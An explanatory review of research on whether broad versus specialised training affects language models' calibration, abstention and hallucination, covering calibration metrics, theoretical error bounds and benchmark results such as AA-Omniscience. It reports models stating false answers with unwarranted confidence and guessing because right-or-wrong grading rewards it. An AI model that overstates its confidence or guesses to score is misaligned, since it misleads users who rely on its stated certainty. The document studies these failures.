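# Does training breadth trade off against calibration and honesty about uncertainty?

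## What do calibration, abstention and specialisation mean?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The best-known systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use general models, which developers train on a wide range of subjects and offer for general use. Developers train a specialised model mainly or additionally on one field, such as medicine, law or chemistry. Training breadth is the number of subjects and kinds of task that a model's training data cover.

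Both kinds of model give wrong answers. A user who cannot check an answer has to rely on how confident the model says it is, which it may express as a percentage, a "probably" or an "I don't know". The reliability of these signals is separate from how often the model is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time. One attaches low confidence to its errors, so its users know which answers to check, while the other sounds equally sure of every answer. Developers rarely publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration scores.

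### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It is also independent of skill, so a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it is always 70% confident.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

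$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M the number of groups, |B_m| the number of answers in group m, acc the share of those answers that are correct, and conf their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. All of the calibration error comes from the more confident answers, which a user is least likely to check.

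A model's ECE depends on which questions it is asked and how they are grouped. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) measured the general model LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination covering 57 subjects. Its ECE over the whole examination was lower than its ECE in most of the single subjects, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. A general model's score over all subjects can therefore make it look better calibrated than it is in a particular subject. To compare it fairly with a medical model, both models have to answer the same medical questions.

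A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores are useless. The model in the example got 69 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 69%, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows that ECE can even rank useless scores above useful ones. For a model that is right half the time, a constant confidence of 50% gets a perfect ECE of 0. A method that assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one gets a poor 0.25, although it separates the two perfectly.

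The constant confidence lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the example of a model whose confidence never rises above one in a thousand. The model could still rank its answers perfectly, but anyone who took its confidence at face value would reject them all.

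The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. The table shows all three measures for the same 100 answers, with only the stated confidence changed.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first 60, 60% for the other 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
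| 75% for the first 60, 60% for the other 40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| 69% for all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |

Lowering the inflated 90% to 75% fixes calibration without changing discrimination. The constant 69% gets a better Brier score than the original confidence because it gains more in calibration than it loses in discrimination. For this reason, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn against treating a better Brier score as proof of better calibration. If a study reports only one of these numbers, readers can't tell which property changed.

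Some researchers have the model return a set of candidate answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. These sets are built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, and conformal coverage is how often they actually contain it.

### Three places to read confidence

All these measures need a confidence figure for each answer, and there are at least three places to get one.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but researchers often take an average instead, so that long answers do not look doubtful just because they are long. Every answer has token probabilities, but ordinary users never see them. Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage ("I am 80% sure"). A third is to check whether the answer contains hedging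 words such as "probably" or "I think". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) turns wording into a number by having a second model score a sentence from 0 to 100 based only on how confident its tone is.

The readings can differ for the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated percentages for five open models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. It held each answer and its stated percentage fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probability. When that text was the bare question, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.57. When it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.76. The stated percentages scored 0.70 in both cases, so which signal was better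 on average depended on the text before the answer. On ECE, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Changing that text could presumably also change how two models rank by token confidence.

Hedging words are even less precise. A model might use "perhaps" differently from a human speaker but still use it consistently, so that a reader could learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged that confidence for each hedging phrase. Within one dataset, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence on new questions with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model.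 When the averages were applied to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but for several of them much of that similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. "Probably" may therefore reflect a different level of internal confidence in an answer about drugs than in one about contracts.

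The way confidence is measured can reverse a conclusion about specialised models. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared models given extra scientific training with the general models they came from. As a group, the science models assigned lower probabilities to their own text but worded it more assertively, so they would seem less confident if judged only by token probabilities and more confident if judged only by their prose. For most purposes the prose matters more, because it is what users read.

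### Abstention, confabulation and the hallucination rate

Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, distinguishes three grounds for it. The question may be ambiguous or beyond anyone's knowledge; the model may lack the knowledge to answer it; or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Only the model's lack of knowledge bears directly on whether it reports its own uncertainty well. A count of refusals that combines all three can make a model that is only cautious appear good at recognising what it doesn't know.

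Abstaining is also easy to overdo. To guard against this, Terven and colleagues use two standard measures together, coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). A model that refuses every question makes no errors, but its coverage is zero.

A model confabulates when it invents something plausible instead of abstaining as it should. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", commonly called "hallucination". Some researchers use "confabulation" only for arbitrary errors, which change when one asks again, and exclude mistakes that a model repeats every time. The wider sense is better for comparing models, because both kinds of error mislead users.

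The hallucination rate puts a number on the choice between guessing and abstaining. It comes from a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident. If i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions, then

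$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Per 100 questions, Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 of the 84 it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-5 to about 49 of 61. Haiku abstained far more often, but a little over half of the answers that each model gave were wrong (about 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5, leaving aside partly correct answers). A low hallucination rate is evidence that a model abstains when it does not know the answer, but most of the answers it does give can still be wrong.

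Other studies use the same word but count different things. Abu Ahmad and colleagues, for example, look for claims that the scientific literature does not support, overstatement, and citations to papers that do not exist. Percentages from studies with different definitions are not directly comparable.

### Knowing one's limits and expressing them

Researchers often group these behaviours under honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the many definitions in use and settles on two components: self-knowledge, a model's ability to distinguish what it knows from what it does not, and self-expression, its ability to express what it knows faithfully in its output. In this technical sense, a model is dishonest whenever its text does not match its internal signals, even if it has no intention to deceive.

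A model can lack an internal signal of uncertainty, or it can have one and fail to express it. In the first case, the model may process a question about a real drug and a question about an invented one in the same way. Changing how it words its answers will not help, because there is no signal to express. In the second case, its internal activity may differ clearly between the two questions while its answers sound equally confident. Researchers can check for this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activity to predict whether a question is answerable. If the probe succeeds where the model's text shows no doubt, the problem is in expression, and there is a signal to recover.

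### Four routes to a specialised model

Developers use quite different methods to make "specialised" systems, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect on uncertainty.

The most common way to specialise a model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model, called the starting model, further on a smaller, chosen set of data. That data may be plain text from the field or worked questions and answers. Meditron's developers, for example, made their medical model by training Meta's general Llama 2 further on medical articles and clinical guidelines. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a medical version now typically follows each more capable general release.

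In reinforcement learning on one kind of task, the model produces several attempts at a problem, a checking procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model is not given example answers to imitate. Terven and colleagues, for instance, had the model produce eight responses each time a question came up in training, and used each response's score relative to the others in its group as the training signal. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the results. What the model learns about guessing depends heavily on how the procedure scores a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

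Developers can also train a model from scratch on the text of one field. Only this approach makes the training data fully narrow, because a fine-tuned medical model still retains what its starting model learned from novels, news and computer code. Jeong and colleagues note that some medical models trained from scratch have outperformed models made by further training, but developers have largely moved to the cheaper practice of adapting general models.

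The last route is retrieval-augmented generation, which changes the information available to the model but not its trained behaviour. A search program finds passages relevant to the question in a collection of the field's documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Real products often combine routes. OpenScholar, a system for questions about scientific literature, uses both document search and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so a difference between it and plain Llama 3.1 could come from either.

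The breadth of a model's training data is independent of the range of questions it is permitted to answer. A hospital can instruct a general model to discuss only appointments without changing how broadly it was trained. A model fine-tuned on medicine, with no such instruction, will usually answer a question about Roman history. If the hospital's assistant declines the history question and the fine-tuned model answers it wrongly, the difference comes from the hospital's instruction and is not evidence of how training affected either model's self-knowledge.

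### Two hypotheses and a way to test them

One hypothesis is that broad training makes a model less honest about uncertainty. A model that has to deal with every subject will have little knowledge of many of them, and if its training rewards fluent answers everywhere, it may learn to produce them whether or not it has the facts. A model trained mainly on one field should have firmer knowledge of that field and a clearer boundary around it. On this view, the specialised model is better calibrated, at least within its field, and abstains more readily outside it.

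The rival hypothesis is that specialising a model makes it less honest about uncertainty. General models learn to some extent to admit ignorance in the later stages of their training, and fine-tuning on a field's questions may weaken this habit because nearly all of them have a definite answer. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports damage of this sort, finding that fine-tuned models can still largely recognise what they don't know but are worse at saying so. On this view, a specialist model is more overconfident than a general one, perhaps in its own field and perhaps in others as well.

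The hypotheses make opposite predictions, but each could hold for a different way of specialising a model. Training from scratch on one field might produce a well-calibrated model, even if fine-tuning a general model makes its calibration worse.

Comparing existing specialised and general models does little to show which kind is better, because the models also differ in size, age, developer and instruction training, each of which can affect confidence. Jeong and colleagues describe the same problem in research on accuracy. On a public medical leaderboard, the general Llama-3-8B scored above the medical BioMistral-7B. That result doesn't show the effect of medical training, because BioMistral was built on an older model from another company.

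A matched pair removes most of these differences by comparing a specialised model with its own starting model, which has the same size and origin. Jeong and colleagues did this for ten medical language models. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether the differences were statistically significant, which the original papers on these models had not done. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and significantly worse in 56.7%. These figures measure only accuracy, but they show how much a specialised model's apparent advantage can depend on the model it is compared with. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used a matched pair to study calibration. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical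 model derived from it, and found that UltraMedical was more overconfident on medical vocabulary.

Both models in a matched pair have had the same broad early training, so comparing them shows the effect of specialising a broadly trained model, but not what the model would have been like without the broad training. Finding that out would require models of equal size trained from scratch on wider and narrower collections of text. A matched pair alone also cannot show whether a difference is due to the specialist field or whether any further training would have had the same effect. A third model, fine-tuned from the same starting point on an equal amount of mixed material, would distinguish between these explanations.

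## Is there a theoretical reason for breadth to cost honesty?

Computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of language model must produce falsehoods. Some of these proofs concern facts that a model has seen too rarely to learn, and others concern models that must be able to produce every valid statement. None of the proofs measures breadth by the number of subjects in the training data, so using them to argue that general models are less honest about uncertainty than specialised ones takes further assumptions.

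### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) study models at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They assume unusually favourable conditions, in which every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is drawn independently from the same source.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from other facts by any rule. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, but "572 is less than 120,523" follows from a rule that a model can learn. The proof also assumes that false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another.

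The argument starts with an estimate of how much the model has not seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the facts in a training set appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new.

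A calibrated model gives these unseen facts about the same total probability as they have in the source, 20%. It cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the other plausible ones, so it spreads that 20% over all of them. Nearly all of them are false, so about 20% of its output is false. In general, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least about the singleton rate, which is the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

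Here, "calibrated" means that a model writes statements about as often as they occur in real text. It doesn't refer to the confidence the model attaches to its answers. Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration because, if the model gives a group of statements too much total probability, scaling that probability down improves its predictions.

### From writing statements to classifying them

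Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived the bound from a more general one. They imagined a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random falsehoods, and the task is to label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test. One labels a statement valid if the model's probability of writing it is above a fixed threshold, and invalid otherwise. The error rate in writing is then tied to the error rate in labelling:

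$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the model and the source in the total probability of the statements above the threshold.

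Suppose the source mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. When it writes about one of the other 200 people, it picks one of 365 dates at random. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones.

The model writes each birthday it knows with probability 1/1,000, above the threshold of 1/364,000, so the test labels it valid. Any particular date for one of the other 200 people has probability 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the test labels it invalid even when it is true. The labels are wrong for 200 of the 1,000 true statements and for none of the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so the labelling error is 10%. Statements above the threshold have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the source, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.2 − 0.003, or about 19.7%, and the model's actual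 rate is 19.9%.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also proved a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid response. With probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples, and |E_c| the number of wrong answers to question c. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model does no worse than 20.0%, so there is little room for a stronger theorem. With only 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.9, and the formula guarantees nothing.

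The bound explains some errors better than others. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages, CVs and indexes, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one reason, since the same parameters must also store many other kinds of information. A model that covers more subjects has more to store, so breadth could lead to more invented references, but their theorem does not measure this effect.

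In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound by varying how often facts were repeated. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film facts. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose only from about 0 to about 50%, because miscalibration increased too.

They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage cut false output by roughly 40% but made the model less calibrated. The effect depended on the timing of the repetition, and in two GPT-2 models late repetition increased false output. All these experiments used one kind of subject matter, so the error rate changed with repetition while the range of subjects stayed the same.

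### Does broader training mean more rare facts?

Breadth would reduce honesty in this way only if a broader training set contained a larger share of facts that appear only once. Whether it does depends on how much text the developer adds along with the new subjects.

Suppose medicine consists of a million equally common facts, and a developer can afford ten million training statements. Each medical fact appears ten times on average if all the statements are about medicine, but only once if they are split evenly among ten fields of the same size. When statements are drawn at random, the singleton rate is about e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of appearances per fact. The rate is about 0.005% for the narrow training set and 37% for the broad one, so the broad model would have to make far more errors on medicine.

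If the developer trains the broad model on a hundred million statements, each medical fact again appears ten times on average, and the singleton rate falls back to 0.005%. The rate rose earlier because a fixed amount of text was spread over more subjects. Developers of general models usually have much more text than anyone who trains a model from scratch on one field, so the case with more text may be closer to practice. Narrow sources can also be full of singletons. For example, most of the dates in a collection of obituaries may appear nowhere else.

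Fine-tuning on one field, such as medicine, has no clear effect on the singleton rate. The added text repeats some facts that appeared once in the original training data, which lowers the rate, and introduces others for the first time, which raises it. The theorem also describes pretrained models, and its bound depends on calibration, which later training can reduce.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible is weakest in science, where known results make some new claims more likely than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of claims that the training data make plausible but don't prove or disprove. A model that writes claims from the frontier makes an average of one discovery for every falsehood if each claim has a 50% chance of being true,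 and nine if the chance is 90%.

In materials science and genomics, models made more correct discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once, and the data's diversity did not explain the effect. The experiments counted discoveries rather than errors, but they suggest that repetition and diversity have to be measured separately. They also suggest that a specialised science model may guess correctly more often about science than about birthdays, because of the kind of facts involved.

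### How abstaining avoids the bound

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates, built from a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers the questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

In the birthday example, such a system can avoid errors by writing something other than what its training text would lead it to predict. Suppose the model writes "I don't know this person's birthday" for each of the 200 people whose dates it has not learned. It then makes no errors. Its labelling error is still 10%, so the first term of the formula is still 20%. But the model abstains 20% of the time and the source never does, so δ is also 20% and cancels the first term.

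This model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense but can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The 800 birthdays it gives are all right, so if it attaches 100% confidence to each, its ECE is zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to both report its confidence accurately and avoid falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala says that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

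The fixed-list system avoids false answers because it can reliably test whether a question is on its list and abstains when it is not. The list could contain a hundred million questions on every subject and the system would work just as well, so its success is not an argument for specialisation. A narrow field does not give the same protection to a medical model that tries to answer whatever it is asked. Neural networks do not have such a test built in, whether their training is broad or narrow.

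### The Māori example

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives an example that bears more directly on breadth. A small model that has no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but a model that has some ability has to estimate how confident it should be. OpenAI uses the example to argue that a model doesn't have to be large to recognize its limits.

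A model has the most difficulty judging what it knows when its knowledge is partial, and further learning makes this easier again. Suppose three models each face 100 questions in Māori. The first cannot answer any, so it is right to always abstain. The second can answer 50. It would make 50 errors if it always answered and withhold 50 right answers if it always abstained, so it has to judge each question separately. The third can answer 95, so it would make only five errors even if it never abstained.

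This gives the hypothesis some support. A model trained on many subjects is likely to have partial knowledge of more of them than a model trained on one, so it has to make more of these difficult judgements. But the difficulty comes from partial knowledge, which broad training can either create or turn into good knowledge. The example also compares a model that has some relevant knowledge with one that has none. Most specialised models have some, because fine-tuning leaves them with most of what their starting models knew, so the example favours, at most, those trained from scratch on one field.

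Even a model that knows no Māori has to recognise that it does not, and must have learned to abstain in such cases. OpenAI offers the Māori example as an illustration and does not report an experiment on it.

OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The model that can answer 50 of the 100 questions would be calibrated if it gave every answer 50% confidence, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Partial knowledge makes this discrimination difficult.

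### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that even if later training can remove hallucinations, they persist because of the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would earn about three points and produce about 997 falsehoods, with no penalty for the falsehoods.

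Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade answers this way. As an example, OpenAI compares two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer subtracted a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4.

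The remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

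This argument does not depend on the subject of the questions or the breadth of the model's training. Selecting a medical model by its score on a right-or-wrong medical exam rewards guessing just as selecting a general model on 57 subjects does. Breadth could matter indirectly, because guessing makes more difference for a model that is often unsure. A specialised developer may also find it easier to choose a penalty for wrong answers, because the right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. That harm varies less within one use, such as checking drug doses, than across everything people ask a general assistant. The developer would still have to put the penalty into the grading, since specialising a model does not change how its answers are scored.

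### Breadth in the theory of language generation

In another line of theory, avoiding falsehoods does provably conflict with a property called breadth. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced this theory, "language generation in the limit", in 2024. A language here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes the theory as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce a string from that language that it has not yet seen. It wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the generator has a winning strategy for every list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and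 so on.

In one example, the strings are integers. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. If the opponent has revealed 7, 12 and 9, the generator can safely answer 13, because every set on the list that contains those three numbers also contains 13. It can continue this way forever without making a mistake, but it may never produce 3 or −40, even if they are valid.

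In this theory, a generator has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string that it has not been shown. With the integers, that is impossible without repeated mistakes. Suppose the lowest number shown so far is −4. The secret set may begin at −4, in which case any lower number the generator produces is false. It may also be all the integers, in which case a generator that stops at −4 leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. More examples do not solve the problem, because the opponent can reveal a lower number whenever the generator settles on a lowest one, and can stop going lower whenever the generator settles on all the integers.

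In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved a general version for a large class of generators that includes models predicting one token at a time. Their later paper removed that restriction. A generator can achieve full breadth and stop making mistakes only if the examples are eventually enough to identify the secret language, and for most interesting lists they are not. The conflict disappears if the generator also receives examples labelled invalid. In the integer game, learning that −5 is invalid would resolve the dilemma. Later training that marks some answers as wrong provides this kind of information.

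The conflict also depends on how strictly one defines breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that for any list that can be numbered, a generator can cover half of the language, in the sense of density, and still make only finitely many mistakes. Half is the best possible, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. For some lists too large to number, they found that a generator can succeed at a given rate of mistakes but not at any lower one. For one such list, the achievable density stays at zero however many mistakes are allowed, so accepting more falsehoods does not always increase breadth.

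*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that a string counts only if the generator produces it early enough. A generator that eventually stops making mistakes can then be forced to a density of zero. A generator that keeps making mistakes, but at a rate that shrinks towards zero, can still reach a density of one half if the deadlines are loose enough. The paper also remarks that the theory's starker predictions, in which generators end up producing only a tiny fraction of the language, increasingly fail to match how real models behave.

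Breadth in these theorems is the share of valid outputs that a model can produce, which has no fixed relation to the number of subjects in the training data. The integer game has a single, very narrow subject, and full breadth is still impossible in it. A medical model that had to be able to produce every true medical statement could face the same difficulty. A general model that gave one safe answer on each of a thousand subjects would avoid it, despite its far broader training.

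The theorems support a limited argument for specialisation. A strategy that works for a list of possible languages also works for any shorter list drawn from it, so ruling out possibilities in advance never makes the generator's task harder. But training a model on medical text does not by itself show which possibilities can be ruled out. The game is also far from ordinary use, because it allows unlimited examples and an opponent who chooses their order. A user with one question needs a right answer or an honest abstention, and does not need a model that can produce every other truth.

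### What theory predicts for general and specialised models

The singleton bound predicts that a pretrained model will make most of its errors on arbitrary facts that its training text rarely repeats. A model trained from scratch on one field should therefore do better than a general model on that field's facts if its training text repeats them more often, but not if the general model's larger training set repeats them equally often. Training models of equal size on different numbers of subjects, while keeping the singleton rate in each subject the same, would separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition. If the broader models still did worse, that would suggest limited capacity or some other effect of breadth itself.

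The theory predicts much less about the specialised models that people mostly use, which are fine-tuned versions of general ones. Their honesty about uncertainty depends on whether they can distinguish the questions they cannot answer and whether later training has taught them to abstain on those questions, and no theorem determines either in advance. Grading answers only as right or wrong should push both general and specialised models towards guessing, but experiments are needed to show how far it does so and whether fine-tuning on one field weakens abstention in others.

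## Do broader general models admit ignorance less often?

General models differ widely in how readily they admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, meaning that it guessed wrongly on 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort. Developers offer both models for use on every subject, so a difference in breadth is unlikely to explain the gap of 55 percentage points.

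### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

Both figures come from AA-Omniscience, the test of short factual questions that introduced this hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues built it around six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct, and "28.0" counts as wrong.

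The models cannot search for answers, so the test measures only what they have stored. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, Jackson and colleagues calculate a net score:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here c is the number of right answers, i is the number of wrong ones, and the denominator is the total number of questions. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The test's instructions ask for an answer only when the model is confident but don't state this penalty, so each model has to set its own confidence threshold. Two models with the same self-knowledge could therefore have different hallucination rates if one answers at 30% confidence and the other only at 70%.

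A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so such a model would have placed fourth. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

The best model depended on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. The net score combines knowledge with caution, so this difference doesn't show that Grok 4 Fast is better at recognising its limits in science. It may know more about science than about other subjects.

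### Equally general models with very different rates

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Rates from the two versions are not comparable. When the questions changed, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15% to 4%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell only from 51% to 50%.

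In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite measure of general capability. Their net scores on the original version of AA-Omniscience were also nearly equal, at 42 and 43. But out of every 100 questions, Argon answered 50 correctly and about 8 wrongly, while Astra answered 63 correctly and about 19 wrongly. Astra answered more questions, and its 13 additional correct answers were almost cancelled out in the net score by about 11 additional errors.

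The table gives approximate results per 100 questions on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calculated from the rates and scores that Artificial Analysis has published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which together imply a hallucination rate of about 57%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
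| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
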